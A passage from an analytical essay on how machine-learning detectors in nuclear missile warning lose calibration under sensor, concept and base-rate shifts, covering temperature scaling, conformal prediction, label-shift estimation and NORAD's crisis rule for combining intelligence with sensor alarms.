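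The developer finds T by taking events with known outcomes that the network was not trained on, and picking the value that gives the best log score. For example, a two-class detector might raise 1,000 alarms on such events, each with a launch logit 4 higher than the other logit. The softmax turns this difference into a launch probability of 98.2%, but only 880 of the alarms were launches. The log score is best when the detector's output is 88%, which requires a difference of about 2, so T is about 2. The detector is now calibrated for these alarms.

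Then new satellites replace the old ones, and only 60% of alarms with a logit difference of 4 are now launches. The stored temperature is a constant that doesn't depend on the images, so it stays at 2 and the score stays at 88%, which is 28 percentage points too high. A temperature of about 10 would correct the score, but an engineer could find that value only from new alarms with known outcomes.

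Refitting the temperature on fresh data would not always restore calibration. If half of the new alarms occur in solar glare and half in clear conditions, and 60% of the first group and 90% of the second are launches, then 75% of all the alarms are launches. The best single temperature, about 3.6, gives every alarm a score of 75%, which is 15 points too high in glare and 15 points too low in clear conditions.

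Temperature scaling has a further drawback when the event is rare. In a two-class detector, a higher temperature moves all probabilities toward 50%. If the launch logit is 9 below the other logit, the launch probability is 0.012%. Dividing both logits by a temperature of 2 raises it to 1.1%, about 90 times as high. A developer who uses a higher temperature to lower some overconfident alarm scores therefore also raises the scores of very many quiet events. Platt scaling, an older method, both rescales the logit and adds a constant to it, which gives the developer more control over low probabilities, but the constant is also fitted to old data.

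### What can change

In the notation of the previous section, X is the sensor data and Y is what the event really is. Covariate shift means that the distribution of X changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the data, stays the same. Concept shift means that P(Y | X) itself changes. (A crisis can also change the base rate of attacks alone, which is a separate kind of shift.)

Many changes to a warning system start out as covariate shift. The retirement of the last Defense Support Program satellites changes the inputs to any detector trained on their data. Snow cover, the angle of the sun and the wildfire season alter the background against which a satellite detects a plume. A new type of missile may burn longer or less brightly than those in the archive. Developers who lack real examples may train on simulated ones, which may leave out something that real sensors pick up.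 Radar has the same difficulty. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that identifies targets in synthetic-aperture radar images, describes these images as highly sensitive to the choice of sensor, the resolution, the viewing angle and the gap between simulation and reality. It adds that such differences can make separate classes of target look more alike.

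Concept shift is a change in how likely each label is given the same data. If a country starts to launch satellites on a rocket that it once used only as a missile, the same plume from the same site becomes less likely to come from a missile. If STRATCOM revised its definition of a missile threat, some events would be labeled differently even though the launches were the same. The last step in the warning chain, inferring an attack from a missile heading for North America, is especially prone to concept shift because it depends on another government's intentions.

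The two kinds of shift often occur together. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) added artificial cloud, noise and blur to satellite images. They classed the result as covariate shift only to the extent that someone could still work out the correct label from the image. When cloud covers the whole scene, P(Y | X) has changed too, and a good detector should be less confident.

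Covariate shift can break a detector's calibration even though P(Y | X) has not changed. A detector that was right for every X would still be right, but calibration requires much less than that. In the earlier example of errors that cancel, an 80% score was correct overall because it covered equal numbers of land events, 95% of which were real, and submarine events, 65% of which were real. If submarines later account for nine in ten of the events with this score, only 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 65% = 68% are real. The 80% score is then 12 points too high, although land and submarine events each look the same as before. A detector calibrated within each group would have stayed calibrated after this change.

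Extrapolation is also a problem because a network computes logits even for an image unlike all its training examples, and nothing in its training forced those logits to be small.

Unlike weather and seasons, which change regardless of the detector, an attacker chooses when and with what to attack, and has reason to prefer conditions that the defender has rarely seen. Real attacks, which matter most, may therefore resemble the training data less than a random sample of future events would. If so, the detector's average error over past conditions would understate the error to expect in an attack.

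### Tests on photographs and medical scans

Most later work on this problem starts from a 2019 study by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues. Lehmann and colleagues summarize one of its main results, that temperature scaling works on familiar data but often fails under even moderate shift. Much of the research that followed used artificially corrupted photographs, and findings on these do not always carry over to natural shifts.

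Roschewitz and colleagues therefore used natural shifts in the largest comparison so far. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. In one, a network learned to judge breast density from one mammography scanner's images and was tested on images from other scanners. In another, a network learned to grade eye disease on images from the United States and was tested on images from France and India, some taken with much simpler equipment. The remaining tasks covered chest X-rays from a second source, tissue slides from new hospitals, images from wildlife cameras in new places and several collections of everyday pictures. The team combined five training methods with ten methods of correcting the scores afterwards.

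The most effective correction for a single network used pictures of surface textures that had nothing to do with any of the tasks. The team added them to the data for fitting the temperature and labelled each one as equally likely to belong to every class. About one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, and plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

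But calibration on familiar images got worse on five of the eight tasks. The launch example suggests why. If 100 textures are added to the 1,000 alarms, each with the same logit difference of 4 and a label of 50% launch, the best temperature rises from 2 to about 2.4 and the score falls from 88% to 84.5%. After the change of satellites, when 60% of alarms are launches, the score is 24.5 points too high instead of 28, but under the old conditions it is now 3.5 points too low. Adding the textures lowers the detector's confidence everywhere without helping it recognize the new conditions.

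Two other measures helped more consistently. The first was to fine-tune a foundation model, which means taking a large network already trained on a vast general collection of data and continuing its training on the task at hand. Fine-tuned models were substantially better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and a further comparison traced this to the earlier training rather than the size of the networks. The second was to average the outputs of three networks, which together form an ensemble. Ensembles were better calibrated than their members on both familiar and shifted data, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models did best of all. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift than applying it to the average. The textures, which helped single networks, often made ensembles worse.

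When the outputs were not corrected afterwards, combining label smoothing with a penalty on very confident outputs gave the lowest expected calibration error on seven of the study's eight tasks. On two of the tasks, this combination halved the calibration error of ordinary training.

### Newer networks and the opposite error

Hekler and colleagues compared three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three established ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs from the web. The newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated on familiar pictures, and they were underconfident, which was unexpected given the older research. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with a calibration error of 9.4 percentage points. An older network, the Vision Transformer, was right 81.8% of the time, with an error of 3.8 points. Temperature scaling cut the error to 1.6 points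 for ConvNeXt and 2.1 points for the Vision Transformer.

When the data shifted to ImageNet-V2, a later set of images collected by the same procedure, the newer networks' calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older networks' error rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. The pattern was similar on 95 artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet.

The newer networks' calibration could have improved even if they could not tell that conditions had changed. If ConvNeXt was consistently underconfident on familiar pictures, its average confidence on them was about 77%, some nine points below its accuracy. A shift that lowered its accuracy by nine points without changing its confidence would then have made it look perfectly calibrated, because its earlier underconfidence would have offset its failure to become less confident. A larger loss of accuracy could make it overconfident.

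Correcting such a network on familiar data removes this margin. With EVA, the calibration error was 1.8 points higher with temperature scaling than without it at the second most severe level of corruption, and 3.4 points higher at the most severe. A warning organization that corrected an underconfident detector in peacetime could therefore make it more dangerous in unusual conditions, even if every test on its archived data showed an improvement.

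The unusual pattern also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and applied 15 kinds of corruption. Calibration error rose along with classification error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers concluded that the earlier robustness came from training on huge amounts of similar data, not from the design of the networks. Missile warning is probably closer to the skin-lesion task than to ImageNet, because its images come from a few specialized instruments, the differences between classes can be subtle, and nobody can collect millions of labelled launches from the web.

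### Satellite images under cloud and noise

Lehmann and colleagues' experiments are the closest of these to infrared warning, although they involve tasks such as recognizing types of land in satellite and aerial images. The researchers kept 16 feature extractors unchanged, or "frozen", and added only a small classifier to each. Eight of the extractors were foundation models trained on images of the Earth from above, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a simple untrained baseline. On clean images, the two trained groups had nearly the same accuracy and calibration. The table gives their average calibration error, in percentage points, on clean images and at the middle of five levels of artificial cloud.

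| Training of the feature extractor | Clean images | Cloud | Cloud, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 3.4 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary photographs | 3.8 | 24.1 | 25.1 |

The average accuracy of all 16 fell from 84% to 34% at this level of cloud, and almost all the calibration errors were overconfidence. Temperature scaling made no useful difference, because the team had fitted the temperatures on 400 clean images for each task, as a developer without cloudy examples would have to do. Simulated sensor noise at the same level did even more damage, giving seven of the 16 calibration errors above 60 points. Blur from the satellite's motion did much less damage.

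Results on clean images were also a poor guide for choosing a detector to use under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 extractors by calibration error on clean images and again under cloud. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Calibration was worst when training data were scarcest, which is a concern for any task with few examples.

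These results seem to conflict with the advice from Roschewitz and colleagues to start from a foundation model and use an ensemble. The studies' different designs probably explain part of the conflict. Roschewitz's group fine-tuned whole networks and tested them on natural shifts, while Lehmann's froze the extractors and added artificial damage. Each member of a Roschewitz ensemble was also a complete network with its own features, whereas each Lehmann ensemble consisted of five small classifiers on the same frozen extractor, so any distortion of the features by cloud affected all five. For one extractor, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered the calibration error by 2.6 points at the middle level of cloud and raised it by 2.7 points at the highest. Replacing the ordinary classifier with a Gaussian process involved the same trade-off as the textures, but much steeper. It roughly halved the error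 under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points.

It is unclear why the extractors trained on satellite images did worse. One possible explanation is that their features changed less when the images deteriorated, which gave the classifier little basis for lowering its confidence. On average, 14% of their outputs on damaged images were wrong with a confidence above 90% even though the features had moved further than usual, compared with 6% for the extractors trained on photographs. But these are correlations, and one satellite model, Panopticon, had stable features and was the least overconfident in that analysis. The two groups also differed in design and size, and the photograph group was trained on more blurred and recoloured pictures.

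The same model can be overconfident or underconfident depending on how a developer uses it. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) finds that CLIP and SigLIP, two of the foundation models that Roschewitz's group fine-tuned, are underconfident when their raw similarity scores are used as probabilities. It describes ordinary trained networks as somewhat overconfident under shift. It proposes using unlabelled new data to choose a new temperature for CLIP or SigLIP, so that the spread of their outputs matches that of an ordinary network. The temperature can then change with the inputs, but the network it is matched to is itself overconfident. A warning organization can therefore infer little from the label "foundation model" about whether a detector's 90% will be too high or too low under new conditions.

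### Radar

There seems to be no published measurement of calibration for military target recognition from radar or infrared data, or for missile warning, though this is based on only a brief search of the open literature, and governments may hold unpublished results. The closest radar study is *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021), in which Patel, Beluch and colleagues used a radar mounted on a test vehicle to record seven kinds of object, such as pedestrians, bicycles and stop signs, in two arranged scenes. They trained ten networks on about 192,000 samples from the first scene. The second scene had a different layout, different driving patterns and new examples of some objects, such as other models of car.

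The networks still recognized most objects in the second scene, but they were severely overconfident in both scenes. Temperature scaling and two more flexible corrections brought confidence much closer to accuracy in the first scene. They also helped in the second, but the networks remained overconfident there. The shift between scenes was mild, with the same radar on the same vehicle, and ordinary road objects are far easier to record than missiles.

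Patel and colleagues also warn that a developer who divides radar frames at random between training and testing will overestimate how well the network copes with new scenes. Frames recorded a few milliseconds apart are almost identical, so the test set will contain near-copies of the training examples. An infrared satellite also records many similar frames of a missile's burn. A fair test would keep all the frames of a launch together in either the training set or the test set, and a harder one would hold back a whole missile type, season or sensor from training.

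### What the guarantees assume

Conformal prediction appears to address unreliable confidence with a mathematical guarantee. It replaces the single probability with a set of labels guaranteed to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%, even if the detector's probabilities are badly calibrated.

Conformal prediction uses a detector's past errors to decide which labels to report for a new event. An engineer takes 99 past events with known labels and computes an error for each, equal to one minus the probability that the detector gave to the true label. The engineer then sorts the errors and finds the 90th smallest, say 0.7. For a new event, the reported set includes every label to which the detector gives a probability of at least 30%. A hot spot with a 95% launch probability gets the set "launch", while one with 55% gets "launch or other". If the new event comes from the same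 source as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that its error is among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true label.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new event with any of the old ones would not change the probabilities. A new sensor breaks this assumption. If 40% of events now have errors above 0.7, the sets contain the true label only 60% of the time, but the crew is still told 90%. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee for language models, and states that a shift between calibration and test data nullifies that guarantee too. The method still did well when the language of the problems changed, with a calibration error of 0.08 against 0.14 for the models'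 raw probabilities. But one variant that had been well calibrated on familiar data did worse than the raw probabilities on a new set of mathematics problems. Such results can justify some trust in a method, but only for the changes tested.

Even without a shift in conditions, the conformal guarantee is weak for rare events because it applies to all events together. Attacks are so rare that sets that always contain only "no attack" would satisfy it. An engineer can require a separate 90% guarantee for attacks, but the ranking then needs at least nine past attacks. With none on record, the only valid procedure is to include "attack" in every set, which gives the crew no information.

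Importance weighting tries to correct for covariate shift by giving each old event a weight equal to how common its kind of data is now, divided by how common it was before. When submarine events rise from half to nine in ten of the events scored 80%, each old submarine event gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and each old land event a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Of the 200 old events, 95 land launches and 65 submarine launches were real, so the weighted share of real launches is (0.2 × 95 + 1.8 × 65) / 200 = 68%. This is the correct figure for the new mix, and the engineer can calculate it without knowing the outcomes of any new events. The same weights can restore the guarantee of conformal prediction.

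The calculation assumes that P(Y | X) has not changed. If the share of apparent submarine launches that are real has dropped from 65% to 40%, the weighted figure is still 68%, but the true figure is 45.5%. No amount of unlabelled data would reveal this, because the images look the same.

The old data must also contain every kind of event that can occur now. Because the weights are unequal, the 200 weighted events give an estimate only about as precise as 122 unweighted ones would. If a kind of event was a thousand times rarer in the archive than it is now, a handful of old cases would determine the result. If a new type of missile has no old examples, calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero, and reweighting the other events cannot replace the missing ones.

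## When the probability of attack changes in a crisis

In a crisis, an attack becomes more probable even if the sensors, missiles and weather stay the same. If nothing else changes, this is a base-rate shift, which machine-learning researchers call label shift. Attacks and other events each look the same as before, but attacks make up a larger share of the total. A simple formula corrects a calibrated score for this shift, but it requires the new base rate, which no sensor measures.

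### The base rate inside a score

A trained detector learns both what attacks look like and how common they are in its training data. If half of its training examples are attacks, it will score sensor data at 50% when those data are equally common in attacks and other events, because half of the training events with such data were attacks. If only one event in a million is an attack when the detector is in use, the same data should get a probability of one in a million.

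Developers have good reasons to train on such an artificial mix. A detector trained on the natural mix could be right 999,999 times in a million by never reporting an attack. For developers who can choose their examples but know nothing about the future mix, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) recommends using equal numbers from each class and correcting the detector afterwards. Developers would have to simulate the examples of nuclear attacks.

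The correction follows from Bayes' rule. A calibrated score s is a posterior that includes the training base rate:

s / (1 − s) = training odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing by the training odds leaves the likelihood ratio, and multiplying that by the current prior odds gives the posterior for current conditions:

posterior odds = [s / (1 − s)] × (current prior odds / training odds)

For example, a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks reports a 0.99 probability of attack. The training odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. The table shows the probability of attack given the same alarm at four base rates.

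| Base rate of attack | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (training mix) | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1/99 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1/999 | 0.099 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/999,999 | 0.000099 | 0.01% |

A crew also needs to know what share of the detector's training examples were attacks. If the share was one in ten, the training odds were 1/9, and a score of 0.99 means a likelihood ratio of 891. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the probability of attack is then 47%, compared with 9% if half the training examples had been attacks.

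The correction magnifies small errors in calibration. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than one percentage point, which a developer could easily overlook in a test on balanced data. But they correspond to likelihood ratios of 99 and 999, which at a base rate of one in 1,000 give attack probabilities of 9% and 50%. A detector with an excellent expected calibration error can therefore overstate the evidence tenfold in its highest-scoring reports.

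Medical researchers use the same correction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker tested it in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). They trained small neural networks on three sets of patient records with equal numbers in each class, then tested them on patients of whom only 20% belonged to the rarer class. Correcting the scores with the true base rate raised accuracy from 67% to 78% for diabetes, from 68% to 79% for liver disorders and from 91% to 93% for breast cancer.

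*ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes software that predicts whether an infection will resist antibiotics before the laboratory has grown a culture. A hospital can enter its own rate of resistance, which it can measure by counting its resistant infections, and the software adjusts each patient's probability to match. The developers assume that a given patient's likelihood ratio is the same at every hospital. A warning center can't measure its own rate this way because it has no attacks to count.

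### Estimating a new base rate from unlabelled events

Machine-learning researchers can estimate a base rate before anyone knows the true labels. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. By January, the detector classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, the share of patients with the disease must have risen, and researchers can calculate the new share.

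One method uses the detector's known error rates. The share of events that it flags is the base rate times the hit rate, plus the share of other events times the false alarm rate. Rearranging gives

base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

With a hit rate of 90%, a false alarm rate of 10% and 26% of events flagged, the base rate is (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the general version of this method finds the correct base rates even if the detector is inaccurate or badly calibrated. The method requires that each class still looks as it did in training, that the training data include every class now present, and that the detector responds differently to different classes.

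Saerens and colleagues proposed another method, based on the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It starts with the training base rate as its estimate, corrects every new score using that estimate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Suppose a detector trained on a balanced mix gives 90% to 26 of 100 new events and 10% to the other 74. The average is 30.8%. With that as the base rate, the scores become 80% and 4.7%, and their average is 24.3%. The next round gives 21.9%, and the estimate settles at 20%, the same answer as before.

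In tests on artificial data, EM was more accurate than the method based on error rates. When the true base rate was 10%, EM's estimate averaged 14.7% and the other method's averaged 18.1%. Both erred toward the training data's base rate of 50%. A doctor might tolerate EM's error of 4.7 percentage points, but that error is 47,000 times as large as a base rate of one in a million.

Later work has improved on these methods, but they still depend on good scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still calls them the two dominant approaches, and proposes a third that beat EM on handwritten digits and small photographs. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, offers a theoretical explanation of why methods like EM perform fairly well in practice. But *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) finds that several methods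 do worse as the detector's scores become more biased. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) finds in simulations that EM's estimates also get worse as calibration gets worse, though using them is still much better than making no correction.

The larger problem for attack warning is that the new data contain no attacks. The detector in the first section, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, would raise about 100 alarms in 100,000 peaceful events, give or take ten. If it raised 110, the formula would give a base rate of about one in 9,000, equivalent to 11 attacks that never took place. If it raised 90, the estimate would be negative. Lipton and colleagues replace negative results with zero when they retrain a classifier, but a warning system cannot use a prior of zero. EM has the same problem, since its estimate on peaceful data would either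 shrink toward zero or settle on a small figure that reflects chance false alarms.

Waiting for labels would not help. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) corrects medical risk scores by multiplying the odds by a constant, chosen so that the average corrected score matches the share of patients who had the medical event. With no attacks among the labelled events, the share of attacks is zero, and the same method would reduce every warning score to zero.

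A crisis also provides little data. Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer window of past events makes an estimate more precise but less current. In the busiest year of Marsh's record, NORAD evaluated 255 possible threats, or about nine every 13 days, the length usually given for the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Even a large sample of events would not reveal an enemy's decision to attack. Pneumonia spreads from patient to patient, so last week's cases are evidence about this week's. But a government can decide to attack without changing anything the satellites detect beforehand, and its first missiles may be the ones the crew is trying to judge. Some methods, such as the one in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025), keep a probability distribution over possible base rates and update it as events arrive. This can avoid an estimate of zero, but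 with no attacks in the data, the estimate depends mostly on the chosen starting distribution. If that distribution is equivalent to having seen one attack in a million events, a thousand more peaceful events would only lower the estimate to one in 1,001,000.

### Where the prior comes from

Historical estimates of nuclear war give a rough starting point. Lundgren examined 66 years of history and put the expected probability of nuclear war from crises, accidents and escalating conventional wars above 50% for the whole period, or about 1% a year if 50% is spread evenly. Marsh's record shows that NORAD evaluated an average of 143 possible threats a year, so if every such war began with a missile attack on North America, the base rate would be about one in 14,000 evaluations. That is surely too high for a quiet day, because many of the wars would begin in other ways or only after a long crisis.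 In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett distinguish 14 scenarios, partly by whether a crisis or a conventional war comes first.

In a crisis, someone has to estimate the probability of attack again. If intelligence analysts put the chance of an attack within 13 days at 1%, and nine events need evaluation in that time, the base rate is about one in 900 evaluations. A balanced detector's score of 0.99 would then mean a posterior probability of 10%. If exercises tripled the number of evaluations and the chance of attack stayed at 1%, the base rate would drop to one in 2,700. The formula for correcting a score requires a probability for a defined event and period, and a count of the other events, so a general statement that "the risk has risen" isn't enough.

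### NORAD's rule for a crisis

NORAD once had a rule that combined political judgment with sensor data, according to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer. He said the rule in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment of attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) bases its model of false warnings partly on Blair's account, which its *Appendix and Supplement* quotes.

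In calm conditions, high confidence required both satellites and radars, as in Marsh's account. In a crisis, strategic warning counted as one of the two required sources, so one type of sensor was enough. Blair warned that high tension and one sensor's false alarm could together convince NORAD that a Soviet attack was under way.

NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor outage might be due to sabotage or jamming. In a crisis, it would treat the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a positive indication of attack. Together, the two parts of the rule imply that NORAD could have reported high confidence even if no sensor had detected a missile.

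Even after a high-confidence warning, the president would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. Barrett and colleagues found no historical case that showed how likely a leader would be to launch on a false warning in a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The advantage of a lower standard was more time to decide. In the same model, a US leader facing submarine-launched missiles most likely has almost no time to decide if two types of sensor must report first, but 3.25 minutes if one type is enough. For ICBMs, the time rises from about 15 minutes to about 20. The model also assumes that a first alarm most likely takes 3.5 minutes on average to resolve, so many alarms about submarine missiles would still be unresolved when the leader had to decide.

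Barrett and colleagues cite a Russian parallel from *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, edited by Pavel Podvig. In a crisis, Russia would probably put its forces on high alert and switch their command system to combat mode. The satellite signal might then matter less for activating Kazbek, the system that carries the leaders' orders. Russian crews could also send a missile attack signal on radar data alone, though possibly with stricter criteria and a longer tracking time. Under its doctrine, Russia could treat an attack on key parts of its warning or command system during a crisis as the start of a first strike. The stricter radar criteria would partly make up for the missing second source, which is an important difference from Blair's description of NORAD.

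Outsiders have few ways to check Blair's account. It appears in his book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, which the publisher says draws on discussions with US and Russian experts, including Russian launch officers. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that a classified study he wrote on launch on warning has so far been impossible to find. The current US rule is not public, and Barrett and colleagues assume that procedures have stayed much the same since about 1975.

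### The rule as a Bayesian update

NORAD's rule resembles Bayes' rule, but it counts sources instead of multiplying their likelihood ratios. It correctly allows the prior to change with the political situation and requires less sensor evidence when an attack is already more probable.

But equal weighting makes sense only if strategic warning changes the odds as much as a sensor alarm does. In the first section's example, a satellite alarm and a radar alarm each had a likelihood ratio of 900. If the peacetime base rate is one in a million, the two alarms together raise the probability of attack to 45%. The next table replaces one alarm with strategic warning of different strengths.

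| Factor by which strategic warning raises the odds | Base rate in the crisis | Posterior after one sensor alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 900 | about 1 in 1,100 | 45% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 100 | 90% |

The rule treats all three cases alike, although the posterior is 50 times higher in the second than in the first. It would give a vague report of tension the same weight as a stolen attack order, and a faint plume the same weight as a perfect track.

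The rule also makes false alarms more dangerous because strategic warning lasts so long. Two sensor alarms have to occur within minutes of each other to be confused with an attack, but a crisis that lasts for weeks overlaps with every alarm in that time. In 1962, US forces spent 30 days at the raised alert levels DEFCON 3 and DEFCON 2. Under Marsh's assumption of one false alarm a year, the chance of at least one in 30 days is about 8%, while the chance that two overlap at some point in those 30 days is about four in a million. If one alarm is enough in a crisis, the second sensor no longer protects against false alarms when leaders are most inclined to believe a warning.

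Strategic warning may not be independent of the sensors either. A crew that expects an attack because of intelligence could interpret an ambiguous track as a missile, and the track could then seem to confirm the intelligence. The two sources would agree only because of the crew's expectation, much as a computer fault can make separate sensors appear to agree.

Another flaw is that two positive sources suffice whatever the third shows, even though a working sensor's silence is evidence against an attack. If a radar detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of other events, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.999, or about 0.1. With a crisis base rate of one in 1,000, the satellite alarm raises the probability of attack to 47%, and the radar's silence lowers it to 8%. The silence is evidence only after a missile would have risen into the radar's view, which may be too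 late for a submarine launch.

An outage differs from silence because a broken radar cannot detect a missile whether or not one is coming. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of an outage if there is an attack, divided by the probability of one if there isn't. If half of all attacks would begin with sabotage or jamming, and the sensor is out of service 1% of the time for other reasons, the ratio is 50. With a base rate of one in 1,000, the outage raises the probability of attack to about 5%. An outage would match the satellite alarm's ratio of 900 only if the sensor were out of service for less than five hours a year in the absence of an attack. A crisis could also make other outages more common, for example if an adversary jams sensors to protect its conventional forces. If the sensor is then out of service 10% of the time without an attack, the ratio falls to 5 and the probability of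 attack to 0.5%. NORAD was right to treat an outage as evidence of attack, but an outage is probably weaker evidence than a detection.

### Uncertain priors and missing signals

In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck ask how to treat uncertainty about the probabilities themselves without breaking the rules of probability. Disagreement about the prior can be included in the calculation. Suppose a commander trusts two analysts equally, and one puts the base rate at one in a million while the other puts it at one in 100. The average is about 0.5%, and an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises it to 33%. Averaging the analysts' separate posteriors, 0.01% and 50%, would give only 25%, which is too low because the alarm is also evidence in favor of the analyst who gave the higher base rate. After the alarm, the commander should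 give that analyst about two-thirds of the weight.

A single figure of 33% doesn't show that the analysts disagree by several orders of magnitude. The average is the right probability to use for an immediate choice based on expected consequences. But if there is time, the commander would do well to ask why the analysts disagree before acting on the average.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2015) presents a later model that links the prior to an adversary's intentions and capabilities. The model estimates the current stage of a crisis from intelligence signals, allowing for signals that depend on one another and sources that may not be credible. It then projects the crisis forward and compares the drawbacks of an alert now with the value of waiting for more information. The prior can therefore rise gradually as preparations for an attack appear,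 whereas NORAD's rule had only two states, crisis and no crisis.

Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to the weeks before Pearl Harbor. They argue that the Japanese fleet's radio silence contained considerable information that US analysts misinterpreted. As with a sensor outage, the value of the silence as evidence depends on how often the fleet would have gone silent without planning an attack. The example supports using missing signals as evidence, but because it was reconstructed by people who knew the attack had happened, it doesn't show that analysts could have chosen good probabilities in advance.

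### Counting the crisis twice

If a detector's posterior probability already accounts for a crisis, a crew that adjusts it for the same crisis will count the crisis twice. Suppose tension has raised the base rate of attack from one in a million to one in 1,000. The detector uses the new base rate and correctly reports a 9% probability of attack for an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 99. The crew thinks the 9% comes from the sensors alone and that the crisis has made an attack a thousand times more likely, so it multiplies the odds by a thousand and wrongly arrives at 99%.

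A crew can also make the opposite mistake. If the detector still uses the peacetime base rate, it reports 0.01%. A crew that assumes this figure already accounts for the crisis would not adjust it, and would underestimate the probability of attack by a factor of 900.

In a long chain of command, officers at several levels could each adjust the figure they receive for the same crisis, so a label such as "includes strategic warning" would have to stay with the number all the way up. That label would be hard to apply to a detector that takes intelligence reports as inputs, such as the software the Defense Innovation Unit has asked industry to build, because the detector may have learned to raise its score when reports of tension arrive. Dividing the detector's odds by the training odds would remove the overall base rate, but the resulting likelihood ratio would still include the effect of the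 crisis.

### A crisis also changes the false alarms

The simple correction assumes that a crisis changes only the frequency of attacks, but governments in a crisis also hold exercises, disperse their forces and test missiles. Barrett and colleagues list several periods of raised Soviet alert, including the Cuban crisis, the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia and the time around NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983. Military activity in such periods can look like preparation for war even if neither side intends to attack.

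Activity such as exercises and tests reduces the likelihood ratio, because it makes alarming data more common when there is no attack. If 99% of attacks and 1% of other events produce a certain pattern, its ratio is 99. If exercises and tests raise that 1% to 10%, the ratio falls to 9.9. At a base rate of one attack in 1,000 events, the posterior probability of attack falls from 9% to 1%.

The extreme case is a salvo fired as an exercise, like the Soviet volley of March 1980. The plumes alone may have a very large likelihood ratio for distinguishing a missile from a wildfire, but their ratio for distinguishing an exercise from an attack is close to 1. Trajectories can add evidence once the missiles are in flight.

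Real attacks may also differ from the simulated ones in the training data, for instance by beginning with sabotage. Lipton and colleagues state that if an unobserved factor affects both the labels and the data, neither label shift nor covariate shift holds exactly. A crisis is such a factor, because it changes both the chance of attack and how the data look when there is no attack.

Methods that estimate the base rate from unlabelled events could then be dangerously wrong. If a crisis doubles the false alarm rate of the first section's detector from 0.1% to 0.2%, the detector will raise about 200 alarms in 100,000 peaceful events. An engineer who still assumes 0.1% would estimate a base rate of about one attack in 900 events. Software using this estimate would raise the score of every later event, even though the extra alarms came from exercises.

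Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that compares the new data with old data reweighted to the estimated base rate. A large mismatch indicates that more than the base rate has changed, which would be a useful sign that the correction has become unreliable. The check could not show whether the cause was a new exercise or preparation for war.

### Reporting the posterior or the likelihood ratio

A designer can build a base rate into the software and show the crew a posterior, such as "9% probability of attack". Alternatively, the designer can show only the likelihood ratio, such as "these data are 99 times as likely if there is an attack as if there is not", and leave people to supply the base rate.

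A decision requires the posterior, which software can calculate instantly. Every command post that uses the same base rate will get the same result. Because people tend to neglect base rates, it helps that officers don't have to do the multiplication themselves under extreme time pressure. Senior officials can also agree more easily in advance on what posterior probability would justify an action.

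The main objection is that the displayed probability depends partly on a political judgment but can look like a measurement. If the base rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the probability that the same alarm signals a real attack rises from 9% to 50% without any new sensor data. An officer who sees only the final figure might think the missile track has become clearer. Whoever sets the base rate also has great influence over the warning, and a mistaken setting would distort the probability shown for every alarm until somebody noticed.

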